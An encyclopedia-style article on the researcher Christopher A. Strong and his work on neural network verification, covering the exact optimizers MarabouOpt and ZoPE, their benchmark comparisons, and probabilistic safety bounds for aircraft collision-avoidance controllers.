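# Christopher A. Strong, researcher in neural network verification and safe control

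## Career, collaborators and the problem he began with

Christopher A. Strong is an engineering researcher who works on mathematical guarantees for neural networks and the vehicles that depend on them. His early papers came from Stanford University, where he worked with Mykel Kochenderfer's group on neural network verification, which means proving that every input in one given set produces an output in another, or finding an input that does not. He later moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where he publishes with the control theorist Claire Tomlin and shares first authorship of a method for computing safe flight regions directly from trajectory data. His main works as first author are MarabouOpt and ZoPE, two programs that compute how bad a network's output can get.

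### Career

In October 2020 Strong had a Stanford e-mail address, which appears on *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues. The published version lists him fourth of six authors. That same month, the journal *Machine Learning* received the article behind MarabouOpt, *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* (2021), by Strong, Wu and colleagues, and published it online a year later. Its last page places him in Stanford's Department of Electrical Engineering, but its first page gives a Berkeley contact address. *ZoPE* (2021), by Strong, Katz and colleagues, gives the same affiliation and contact address. He most likely did this work at Stanford and had moved to Berkeley, or was about to, when it appeared.

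From then on, Berkeley is his only listed affiliation. *A framework for evaluating human driver models using neuroimaging* (Strong, Stocking and colleagues, 2024) gives his department as Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from Tomlin's project on safe learning, lists him as "Chris Strong" among six Berkeley contributors. The latest paper, *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise* (Bajelani, Strong and colleagues, June 15, 2026), still lists him at Berkeley.

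These papers give affiliations but no degrees, job titles or date for the move. ZoPE acknowledges a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship but doesn't name its holder. The journal article lists his researcher identifier, ORCID 0000-0002-8914-6852, which helps distinguish him from other people called Christopher Strong.

### Collaborators and funding

Strong's Stanford work built on tools that his co-authors had already made. Guy Katz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was first author on both Reluplex (2017), a verification algorithm, and Marabou (2019), a program that implements it. MarabouOpt extends Marabou. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, and Kochenderfer, of Stanford's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, were co-authors on Reluplex. Kochenderfer had also worked with Kyle Julian on compressing an aircraft collision avoidance system into neural networks,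 which gave the group a practical system to verify. Haoze Wu, who earned a Stanford PhD under Barrett in 2024, led the work on running Marabou in parallel and later worked on Marabou 2.0.

Strong wrote the ZoPE paper with Sydney Katz and Anthony Corso, both in Kochenderfer's department. The three and Kochenderfer had earlier connected an image generator to an image-based aircraft controller, and the combined network became one of ZoPE's test problems.

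At Berkeley, Strong worked with Claire Tomlin, whose field is hybrid systems and control. Her work includes air traffic and combining machine learning with control theory, according to *Claire Tomlin*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Strong's closest collaborator in this period was Jason Choi. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) lists the two as equal first authors. Choi had moved to the University of California, Los Angeles by the time of the 2026 follow-up, whose first author, Mohammad Bajelani, works at the University of British Columbia. For the driver study, which needed brain scans, Strong and Tomlin worked with the Berkeley neuroscientists Tianjiao Zhang and Jack Gallant.

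Most of the funding for this work came from American defense and aviation agencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported MarabouOpt and ZoPE, and ZoPE also had a grant from NASA's University Leadership Initiative. Choi, Strong and their co-authors thank the same NASA program, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research for supporting the 2025 safe-set paper. Kwanjeong, a Korean foundation, supported Choi personally. Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council funded the 2026 paper, and the driver study lists no funder.

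### What a verifier has to prove

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Each hidden unit then replaces a negative result with zero, so a unit whose result is ẑ outputs z = max(0, ẑ). A unit is active when ẑ ≥ 0 and inactive otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function.

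The usual way to check such a network is to run it on a large sample of inputs, which leaves open what happens between the samples. Liu and colleagues write the alternative as an implication. Given a network f, an input set X and an output set Y, show that

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

For an image classifier, X might be the set of images within a distance ε of a photograph, and Y the set of outputs in which the correct label has the highest score.

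A network with two hidden units is enough to show where the difficulty lies. Let it have one input x and compute

z₁ = max(0, x), z₂ = max(0, −x), y = z₁ + z₂.

This is the absolute value of x. When X is the interval from −1 to 1, the property "y ≤ 1" holds and "y ≤ 0.5" fails, with x = 0.8 as a counterexample. A program has only the weights to work from, and the approach that takes the least computation is to bound each unit separately. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1, because bounding the units separately ignores the fact that z₁ and z₂ are never large together.

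Checking each activation pattern recovers that fact. When only the first unit is active, y = x, and when only the second is active, y = −x. Both are active only at x = 0, and no input leaves both inactive. In every case y ≤ 1. But n hidden units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so the computation needed for an exact answer grows quickly with n.

### Why the problem is hard

There is probably no method that can verify every neural network quickly. Strong and colleagues cite the Reluplex paper for the result that verification is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

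A computer can efficiently confirm that the property fails if it is given the activation pattern at which the failure occurs. The network is linear under that pattern, so the search for a bad input is a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), which computers can solve in polynomial time.

For the other half, it is enough to build a network out of a problem already known to be hard. The standard choice is 3-SAT: given m clauses, each of the form "a or b or c", where the terms are true-false variables or their negations, can one assignment make every clause true? One way to do the translation is this:

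1. Give the network one input q between 0 and 1 for each variable, and write "not q" as 1 − q.
2. For each clause, compute 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
3. For each variable, compute the penalty q − max(0, 2q − 1). It is zero when q is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it punishes answers that are neither true nor false.
4. Output the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties.

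The output never exceeds m, and it reaches m exactly when some true-false assignment satisfies all the clauses. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Networks trained for a practical purpose are often much easier to verify than networks built to encode a logic puzzle, and Strong and his co-authors point to large recent gains on trained networks. But NP-completeness does explain why so many verifiers use approximations, and why it matters what their results mean.

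A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property does hold. In the 2021 journal article, it is complete if any violation it reports is real. The survey's definition of completeness is stricter because it also rules out the answer "unknown". A program that answered "unknown" to everything would be useless, but it would be sound and complete by the article's definition. The survey separately lists termination, meaning that the program always finishes. All the methods it covers are sound and terminating, but not all are complete. The unit-by-unit bound above is typical of the incomplete ones. It would correctly confirm that y ≤ 3, but for y ≤ 1 it has to answer "unknown" or report a violation that isn't real.

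### The families of verifier

Liu, Strong and their co-authors group verification methods by whether they use reachability, optimization, or a search that relies on one of the two. They wrote simplified versions of the methods in the programming language Julia and compared them on common problems.

Reachability methods pass the entire input set through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the output set lies inside Y. ExactReach computes the output set exactly, as a union of polytopes (shapes cut out by linear inequalities), but the number of polytopes can grow exponentially. Ai2 is faster because it uses a simpler shape guaranteed to contain the true set, but the extra area can cause false alarms, where a safe network appears to violate the property.

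Optimization methods encode the network as a list of constraints. NSVerify and MIPVerify write it as a mixed-integer program, in which a yes-or-no variable records whether each unit is active, and use a general-purpose solver to search for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Such an input is a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver proves that none exists. Both tools are sound and complete. MIPVerify could already maximize an output as well as check whether a property holds, which made it the natural competitor to MarabouOpt.

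Methods that combine search with reachability start from a rough bound and divide the problem wherever the bound is too loose. ReluVal, for example, splits the input region. On the two-unit network, one split at x = 0 is enough, because on each half one of the units always outputs zero, which makes the simple bound of 0 to 1 for y exact. ZoPE is also a method of this kind.

Reluplex and Marabou, which combine search with optimization, divide up the activation patterns instead. At each step they loosen z = max(0, ẑ) to the two linear conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ, and solve the resulting linear program. Suppose the program is searching for an output above 1 in the two-unit network, with the upper bound of 1 on each unit already known. The loosened problem has a solution at x = 0 with z₁ = z₂ = 1, but it is spurious because both units actually output 0 there. The program then splits on the first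 unit. If that unit is active, x is at least 0, the second unit has to output 0, and y = x can't exceed 1. If it is inactive, y = −x and the same limit applies. Neither branch allows an output above 1, so one split is enough to prove the property.

The survey excludes closed-loop safety, meaning safety when a network's output moves a vehicle and the vehicle's new position becomes the next input. It also excludes the effect of rounding errors on the verifiers. Both matter to anyone who wants to use these proofs, but closed-loop safety matters more for aircraft. Strong's 2021 controller papers and his Berkeley work both deal with it.

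### The test networks

Two families of aviation networks recur in Strong's Stanford papers. One, the ACAS Xu family, comes from a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. It has 45 fully connected networks, each with 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Each network takes five inputs that describe the geometry of an encounter between two aircraft. Its five outputs are the predicted costs of the possible actions, and the system advises the action with the lowest cost.

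The Reluplex paper supplied the standard properties to check on these networks. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, which makes 180 problems. For property 1, a verifier must determine whether the outputs always stay inside a certain polytope, and for property 2, whether they ever enter one. Strong and colleagues show with ZoPE that this difference has a large effect on running time.

The networks are tiny by current standards, but 300 units still allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns in principle. Many of these patterns cannot occur for any input (like the one with both units inactive in the small example), and verifiers depend on ruling them out in large groups.

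TinyTaxiNet takes a gray-scale picture of a taxiway, shrunk to 16 by 8 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the center line and its heading relative to that line. A controller uses these two outputs to steer. Strong, Wu and their co-authors tested three versions, each with one convolutional layer (which applies the same small filter across the picture) and two ordinary layers, with a total of 32, 64 or 128 ReLU units.

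TinyTaxiNet has fewer units than an ACAS Xu network but many more inputs, 128 against 5. Cutting every input range in half once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 3 × 10³⁸ for TinyTaxiNet, which is far too many for a verifier that relies on splitting the input region.

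## How to turn a verifier into an optimizer

Suppose a network steers a car from camera images, and each pixel may be off by up to 5%. A verifier can determine whether the steering error ever exceeds 10 degrees, but it can't directly compute the worst error. Faster methods put bounds on the answer, but these can be too loose to use, such as a range of −40 to 80 degrees for the most extreme steering angle. In the journal article behind MarabouOpt, Strong and colleagues explain how to find the exact value using verifiers that only give yes-or-no answers.

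### Two optimization problems

Output optimization means finding the largest value that a weighted sum of the network's outputs takes over an input set X:

maximize cᵀf(x) subject to x ∈ X.

The user chooses the weights c. If c picks out the steering output, the answer is the most extreme steering angle. If c is +1 for one output and −1 for another, the answer is the most the first can exceed the second. To maximize a nonlinear objective such as y², the user adds layers that approximate the squaring function and optimizes the longer network.

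The minimum adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an original input x₀ that produces a bad output, for instance the smallest change to a picture of a person that makes a classifier report a stop sign. If Y is now the set of bad outputs, the problem is

minimize ‖x − x₀‖∞ subject to f(x) ∈ Y.

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single input. For an image, a value of 0.05 means that no pixel changes by more than 0.05. Linear constraints can express this norm, so the same solvers can still handle the problem.

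### Four routes from yes-or-no to a number

Bisection works with any sound and complete verifier without changes to its code. It starts from a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the optimal value p\*, picks the midpoint d, and uses the verifier to check whether the objective can exceed d. If it can, d becomes the new lower bound; otherwise, d becomes the new upper bound. Starting from a range of width 1, it takes 14 calls to bring the gap below 10⁻⁴. Strong's co-authors Katz and Barrett had already used bisection to find minimal adversarial examples, and his co-authors Julian and Kochenderfer had used it to stress-test an image-based controller. However, every call starts a new and possibly slow search, largely of regions that earlier calls have already covered.

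Exact reachability methods need less. They end with the set of possible outputs as a union of convex pieces P₁, …, Pₖ, and the maximum over a union is the largest of the separate maxima:

p\* = maxᵢ max { cᵀy : y ∈ Pᵢ }.

Each inner maximum is one linear program. This can be less work than verification, because checking that a piece lies inside a permitted output set takes one linear program for each linear constraint defining the set. The exponential growth in the number of pieces slows the optimizer as much as the verifier. A program that doesn't record which inputs led to each piece can compute the worst output but can't produce the input that causes it. With that record, a program can also solve the perturbation problem by mapping the bad outputs back to pieces of the input space and finding the point nearest x₀ in each.

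Mixed-integer methods such as MIPVerify need the smallest change. A standard way to write a ReLU with its yes-or-no variable a, given bounds L ≤ ẑ ≤ U on the unit's input with L negative and U positive, is

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ U·a, z ≤ ẑ − L·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

When a = 1, these constraints force z = ẑ, and when a = 0, they force z = 0. Verification has no objective. To optimize the output, one drops the output constraint and adds cᵀy as the objective. For the perturbation problem, one uses the distance from x₀ as the objective and requires the output to lie in the bad set. MIPVerify already handled both problems this way.

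Search methods need more changes. A verifier that searches can stop at the first counterexample, but an optimizer has to continue because there may be a worse failure elsewhere. It can use branch and bound, which keeps track of the best value found so far and computes an upper bound for each remaining region. If a region's bound is below the best value, the optimum can't be there, so the program discards the region. Search methods differ in how they compute the upper bound. ReluVal would compute it from an approximate output set, as Strong's later program ZoPE does, and Reluplex computes it from a relaxed linear program.

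### MarabouOpt step by step

Strong and colleagues took the Reluplex route in MarabouOpt. Each region in its search is a partial activation pattern, with some ReLUs fixed and the rest undecided. For each region, the program does the following:

1. It relaxes each undecided ReLU to z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ, as Reluplex does, and sets z = ẑ for active units and z = 0 for inactive ones. Upper and lower bounds on every ẑ and z, which a preprocessing pass has tightened, also apply. Without them an undecided unit's output could grow without limit.
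2. It solves the linear program that maximizes the objective under these constraints. The relaxation allows everything the real network can do in that region and some things it can't, so the result is an upper bound on the true maximum there.
3. It discards the region if the linear program has no solution, or if the bound is below the best value found so far.
4. Otherwise it checks whether the solution satisfies every ReLU constraint exactly. If so, a real input reaches the bound. The bound is then the true maximum for the region, and MarabouOpt records it as the new best value.
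5. If the solution is spurious, it picks an undecided ReLU and splits the region in two, one with that unit active and one with it inactive.

The choice of unit in step 5 affects only how fast the search runs. A program can take the earliest undecided unit or the one whose constraint the solution violates most. Once every unit is fixed, no relaxation remains and the linear program is exact, so the search always finds the true optimum given enough time.

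On the two-unit network for |x|, MarabouOpt can make the same split as Reluplex, but each linear program now returns an upper bound on the output. The first gives 2, which no input can produce. The active branch gives 1, which the network outputs at x = 1, so MarabouOpt accepts it. The inactive branch also has an upper bound of 1, so it can't improve on that, and the maximum is 1.

The article's own example is a slightly larger tree. With no ReLUs fixed, the linear program gives a bound of 20, but its solution violates a ReLU constraint. Fixing one ReLU creates two branches. The first has a bound of 17, again with a solution that violates a constraint, and the second has no solution, so its bound is −∞. Fixing a second ReLU in the first branch gives two more branches, with bounds of 9 and 7. The solution with value 9 satisfies all the constraints, and the other branch can't exceed 7, so the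 algorithm discards it and returns 9 after solving five linear programs. Bisection on a starting range of 0 to 20 would need 18 calls to the verifier to reach a gap below 10⁻⁴, and each call would require its own search.

### The test

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with MarabouBin, their name for bisection on the ordinary Marabou verifier. Each query ran on one processor with 8 GB of memory and a limit of two hours. The 785 queries came from three families of network:

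- On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 180 output queries asked how far the expected output could rise above an adversarial one, over the input regions of properties 1 to 4. Another 225 queries asked for the smallest change to one of the five inputs that would produce the bad output in property 2.
- On the three TinyTaxiNet networks, 180 output queries asked for the largest sideways distance the network could report when every pixel of a training image may vary by a fixed amount, at most 0.08.
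- On four networks that recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, 200 perturbation queries asked for the smallest change that makes the network report a chosen wrong digit. No pixel could change by more than 0.05, about 13 steps on a gray scale of 0 to 255. These networks had 100, 200, 400 and 800 ReLUs.

| Queries | Total | MIPVerify | MarabouOpt | MarabouBin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, output | 180 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
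| ACAS Xu, perturbation | 225 | 138 | 174 | 123 |
| TinyTaxiNet, output | 180 | 180 | 126 | 120 |
| MNIST, perturbation | 200 | 61 | 14 | 29 |
| All solved | 785 | 469 | 411 | 354 |

At least one program solved 522 of the queries, and none could solve the remaining third within two hours. MIPVerify solved the most overall, but the totals depend on how many queries of each kind the authors included. MarabouOpt solved more on ACAS Xu (271 against 228), and MIPVerify solved more on the two sets of image networks (241 against 140). MIPVerify solved 90 of the 180 ACAS Xu output queries in under 20 minutes altogether, but couldn't solve any of the other 90 in two hours each. MarabouOpt took about 17 hours to solve 97, including some that MIPVerify couldn't. The authors call the two programs complementary, and the results support this. Only MIPVerify solved 86 of the queries, only MarabouOpt solved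 another 36, and together the two solved all but three of the 522.

MarabouOpt did better than bisection on three of the four sets and was usually faster. On MNIST, bisection solved 29 queries and MarabouOpt solved 14. The article leaves this for further investigation, but one likely reason is that bisection first checks whether a change of at most 0.025 can fool the network. If it can, bisection never has to examine the full range of 0.05, where more ReLUs are undecided. MarabouOpt works on the full range from the beginning. The three queries that only bisection solved were also perturbation queries, which fits this explanation.

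Exact answers can show how much a single network's robustness varies from image to image, which an average score would hide. On the smallest MNIST network, MarabouOpt found one image that the network misread after a change of 0.001 per pixel, less than one step of the gray scale. Another image needed a change of at least 0.048 per pixel before the network took it for a 7.

MarabouOpt could probably have done better in this comparison, because the authors didn't use Marabou's parallel mode and ran the tests before Marabou gained a method of computing tighter bounds. MIPVerify was the only outside competitor, and the authors acknowledge that extending other verifiers in the same way might produce a stronger one.

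### Exact optima against attacks

Most people look for a network's failures with an adversarial attack, a local search for a bad input. Strong and colleagues ran three attacks on the output queries. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step to the edge of the input set in the direction that raises the objective. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves back into the set whenever it leaves. LBFGS also uses an estimate of how the gradient changes.

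All three attacks were fast, with median times of 0.13, 0.19 and 0.35 seconds, although a problem in the paper's implementation of LBFGS made a few runs far longer, one over an hour and a half. LBFGS came closest to the exact optima. The attacks' values were often similar to the true maximum, but on some queries the gap was substantial.

An attack reports a value that some real input reaches, so the true worst case is either equal to it or worse. Underestimating the worst case hardly matters to someone trying to improve a network, but it is a serious problem for someone certifying an aircraft. Strong and his coauthors make roughly the same distinction. They write that an approximate answer may often be "close enough" where nobody needs a guarantee, and that an exact optimizer may be the better choice where strict guarantees are required. They also note that an incomplete verifier can quickly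 compute an upper bound on the optimum, which is enough for some purposes. Combining this with the lower bound from an attack would give an interval containing the true value, and if the interval is narrow there is little reason to compute the exact number.

The gaps were measured only on queries that an exact program finished, so it is unknown how far the attacks fall short on harder ones.

### The size of the networks

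The largest network in these tests has 800 ReLUs. The authors note that by 2020, approximate verifiers could handle some networks with hundreds of thousands of units. They argue, however, that a safety-critical system may need a stronger guarantee than approximate methods give, and that MarabouOpt could be made much faster. They suggest running it in parallel, choosing the ReLU to split on more cleverly, splitting the input region as well, and adopting more of MIPVerify's preprocessing.

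This is a good reason to want exact methods, but it doesn't show that they can scale to larger networks. The best program solved 61 of the 200 MNIST queries. The argument is stronger for aviation, where the networks that need certifying can be as small as those of ACAS Xu. Even there, an exact optimizer in 2021 could finish a little over half of the output queries.

### Exact methods in 2025 and 2026

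Yes-or-no verification has improved a lot since then. The best evidence is *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which compares thirteen tools on common problems. Its ACAS Xu set has 186 queries, some of which originally took days or never finished. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's units fixed, so the number of parameters overstates the difficulty.

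Verifiers still have clear limits. On one set of 60 robustness queries, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 63.3%, although the image classifiers had been trained with the aim of making them easier to verify. Kaulen chose these queries to be hard, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of them in 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the full collection of 60,000 queries he drew from timed out. A tool can also give wrong answers even if its method is sound in theory. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample, and one from the winner.

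Marabou didn't enter the competition, although its team supplied one of the problem sets and Strong's co-author Haoze Wu helped write the report. The leading tools compute bounds on graphics processors and combine these bounds with branch and bound. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

The competition asks only yes-or-no questions, so these results don't show how long the tools would take to find an exact maximum. The tools could serve as the verifier in a bisection, and those that use branch and bound have the structure that Strong and his co-authors showed how to convert into an optimizer. But verifying an ACAS Xu query in two minutes is a different task from solving one of the 180 output queries from 2021.

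*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) describes exact optimization as still computationally challenging, especially for deep and large networks. The paper's method first prunes the network by removing weights or whole units that contribute little. In tests on more than 1,000 trained networks, this made exact optimization between ten and ten thousand times faster. Pruning removes some of the yes-or-no variables and tightens the bounds L and U in the mixed-integer constraints, which lets the solver rule out more cases early. However, the pruned network loses some accuracy, and the optimum is exact only for that network. That is fine for an engineer who uses the network as a stand-in for a chemical process and can choose which version to use. It would help with certification only if the pruned network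 were also the one used in flight.

Other researchers have given up the guarantee so they can handle larger networks. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) follow the gradient uphill and restart from a slightly altered point when progress stalls. Their largest networks have 8 layers of 10,000 ReLUs, a hundred times as many units as the largest in the MarabouOpt tests. They cite the article by Strong and his co-authors among several examples of verification that could benefit from better mixed-integer formulations, but they don't run MarabouOpt or build on its search. They score each method against the best value that any of the methods found, so their results don't show how far those values lie below the true maximum.

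## How to bound networks with few inputs, and the aircraft controllers built on them

MarabouOpt splits on ReLUs, and a network can have many of them. But controllers often have only a few inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do. Strong and his co-authors wrote ZoPE for such networks, and it splits the input set instead of the ReLUs. They posted the paper in June 2021 and published it at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2022. ZoPE stands for Zonotope Propagation with Eagerness. Strong and his colleagues call an optimizer eager if it spends little time bounding a region before splitting it.

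### Why few inputs help

In a small enough box of inputs, most ReLUs are either always active or always inactive, so the network is close to linear and easy to bound. Splitting the input set once can fix many ReLUs in one of these states. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that such a split also tightens the bounds at every layer, while fixing a single ReLU may not tighten the bounds at earlier layers.

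However, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A program that splits boxes only where its bounds are loose needs far fewer than a full grid, but the worst case is no better.

### Passing a zonotope through a network

A zonotope is the set of points c + Ge, where c is its center, the columns of the matrix G are its generators, and each entry of e ranges from −1 to 1. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. A layer's weights W and biases b map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope with center Wc + b and generators WG. Since all the units share the same e, the zonotope shows which of them rise and fall together.

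A ReLU bends the shape, so the result is no longer a zonotope and the program has to approximate it. ZoPE uses the rule from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced in 2018. If the input ẑ of a unit ranges from L to U and crosses zero, the rule replaces z = max(0, ẑ) with

z = λẑ + μ + μe′, where λ = U/(U − L) and μ = −UL/(2(U − L)).

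Here e′ is a new entry between −1 and 1, so every undecided unit adds a generator. The formula describes a slanted band around the ReLU's graph, and Singh and colleagues proved that this slope minimizes the band's area. Units whose input range doesn't cross zero need no approximation.

For the two-unit network for |x|, with x between −1 and 1, the two slopes are ½ and −½. The x terms cancel in the sum, so the zonotope gives an output range of exactly 0 to 1, compared with 0 to 2 when the units were bounded separately.

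### ZoPE step by step

ZoPE minimizes an objective, so a user who wants a maximum minimizes the negative of the objective. ZoPE starts with the whole input set as a single region.

1. It passes the region through the network as a zonotope. The resulting zonotope, with center c and generators G, contains every output the region can produce.
2. It finds the lowest value of the objective on that zonotope, which is a lower bound for the region. If the objective is a weighted sum aᵀy + b, the answer is aᵀc − ‖Gᵀa‖₁ + b, where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. (The paper prints a plus sign before the middle term, which gives the maximum.) Any other convex objective requires solving a convex program.
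3. It runs the network on the center of the region. The network really produces this value, so the true minimum can't be higher.
4. It compares the best value found so far with the lowest bound of any open region and stops if the gap is small enough. In most of the tests the limit was 10⁻⁴.
5. Otherwise it takes the region with the lowest bound, cuts it in half across its widest side, and returns to step 1 with each half.

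The authors also tried using gradients to choose the cut and to find a better point than the center in step 3, but neither helped much. Most of the gap usually comes from the looseness of the zonotope, and a better point doesn't reduce that.

Suppose ZoPE has to minimize ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 2. The true minimum is 0, at x = 0. For the first unit, L = −1 and U = 2, so λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3. The second unit's input runs from −2 to 1, so λ = 1/3 and μ is again 1/3. Adding the two gives

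y = x/3 + 2/3 + (e₁ + e₂)/3,

which is lowest at x = −1 and e₁ = e₂ = −1, where it equals −1/3. The center, x = ½, gives a real output of ½. The search then goes as follows:

| Region with the lowest bound | Lower bound | Best value found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| −1 to 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| −1/4 to 1/2 | −1/12 | 1/8 | 5/24 |

After each split, one half doesn't contain zero. The network is linear on that half, so the bound there is exact, and it's too high for ZoPE to return to that half. For instance, the first split leaves the half from ½ to 2 with a bound of ½, when the best value is already ¼. The gap halves with each split and falls below 10⁻⁴ after 14.

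In this example, bounding the units separately would have given the right answer immediately, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, whereas the slanted band includes negative values. Zonotopes are more useful in deeper networks, where many units depend on the same few inputs.

### Three kinds of problem

ZoPE can minimize any convex function of a network's output, such as a weighted sum or the distance from the output to a chosen point. Minimizing that distance shows how close an image generator can come to a given photograph.

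It can also handle two networks in series with a disturbance between them:

minimize g(f₂(f₁(x) + z)) subject to x ∈ X, z ∈ Z.

For example, f₁ might generate camera images, z might be noise added to them, and f₂ might steer by the noisy images. ZoPE passes a region of X through f₁ and pads the result with the noise set Z. Splitting X more finely doesn't shrink this padding, so passing a zonotope on through f₂ would leave an error that splitting can't remove. ZoPE therefore solves the second half exactly, for example as a mixed-integer program, which requires a full optimization at every step of the search. Strong and his coauthors expect this approach to scale poorly as the noise set and the second network grow, and they report no experiment on it.

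The last problem is to find the largest difference between the outputs of two networks given the same input, for example a large network and a compressed copy. ZoPE passes the input region through both networks and draws a box around each output set. If the boxes have centers c₁ and c₂ and half-widths r₁ and r₂ along some output, the two networks can differ there by at most |c₁ − c₂| + r₁ + r₂. This bound doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input, so it only becomes tight in small regions.

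The researchers tried this on an image generator with four layers of 256 ReLUs and a smaller one with two layers of 128, with a permitted gap of 0.1. They mapped the worst differences, each summed over 128 pixels, on a scale from about 10 to 20, or roughly 0.1 per pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. The map shows where the smaller network needs more training.

### How much faster it is

Strong and colleagues compared ZoPE with the verifiers Marabou, nnenum and ERAN on the four standard ACAS Xu properties. Each program had one processor core and 300 seconds per problem. ZoPE was about 25 times as fast as the next best tool on property 1, but only competitive on properties 2, 3 and 4.

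To check property 1, it is enough to find the largest violation of each linear constraint, which the formula in step 2 gives directly. For property 2, a bad output has to satisfy all the constraints at once. When a quick check can't rule out such an output for a region, ZoPE has to solve a linear program.

In the other speed test, Strong and his coauthors ran 25 queries on a four-input network that joins an image generator to an aircraft controller. ZoPE took 13.5 seconds in total. The baseline, which they built themselves, divides the two aircraft-state inputs into a grid and solves a mixed-integer program in each cell. It was fastest with a 5 × 5 grid, which took 1,171 seconds, more than 85 times as long as ZoPE. A 3 × 3 grid took 3,728 seconds because the individual programs were harder, and a 15 × 15 grid took 2,473 seconds because there were so many programs to solve.

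These margins are large, but the comparison has some weaknesses. nnenum and ERAN normally run in parallel. ERAN also stopped before its time limit on some problems, for reasons the authors couldn't determine, and they warn that this may have affected its timings. They didn't include MarabouOpt.

All the tests used four or five inputs, so the paper doesn't show how many inputs a network can have before splitting the input stops being practical. The authors expect the method to scale poorly to high dimensions, and they describe the growth in running time with input dimension, depth and width as "often prohibitive". In the 2019 branch-and-bound paper, input splitting was highly effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate for large networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable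 for applications such as image classification. TinyTaxiNet has 128 inputs, which is too many for this method unless something else supplies them.

### From one decision to the probability of a collision

A bound on a network's output covers only one of the hundreds of decisions an aircraft acts on in a row. Sydney Katz led two papers in 2021 on closed-loop safety, both with Strong and Kochenderfer.

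In March 2021, Katz, Julian and colleagues studied aircraft collision avoidance in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. Earlier methods computed every state the aircraft could reach and called the system unsafe if any of them was a collision. When two aircraft accelerate unpredictably, some possible sequence of accelerations nearly always leads to a collision, so these methods would call the system unsafe even if a collision was very unlikely. Katz and colleagues instead wanted an upper bound on the probability of a collision.

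Their procedure has three stages:

1. Divide the possible states into cells, and use a verifier (ReluVal) to find every advisory the network could issue somewhere in each cell. If there is more than one, split the cell, down to a minimum size.
2. Give every collision cell a probability of 1, and work out the rest from the cells they can lead to, always assuming the worst.
3. Split the cells where those worst-case assumptions make the most difference, and repeat until the numbers settle.

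For stage 2, let A(c) be the advisories possible in cell c. Suppose an advisory can have several outcomes, with probabilities pᵢ, and outcome i can land the aircraft in any cell of a set Nᵢ. The bound is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Nᵢ of P(c′)).

For example, if one advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they reach have collision probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, the weighted sum is 0.033. If the network might also issue a second advisory in the starting cell, with a sum of 0.05, the cell gets the larger value, 0.05. Because the method takes the maximum over both the cells reached and the possible advisories, the result is never below the true probability under the assumed model of motion.

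To save much of the work in stage 1, the program first runs the network on the corners of a cell. If the outputs differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the input dimensions where they differ. The full problem took 656 seconds with this method, against an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

The test case was VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modeled on the vertical logic of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. The inputs are the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. A near mid-air collision means they are also within 100 feet vertically at that point.

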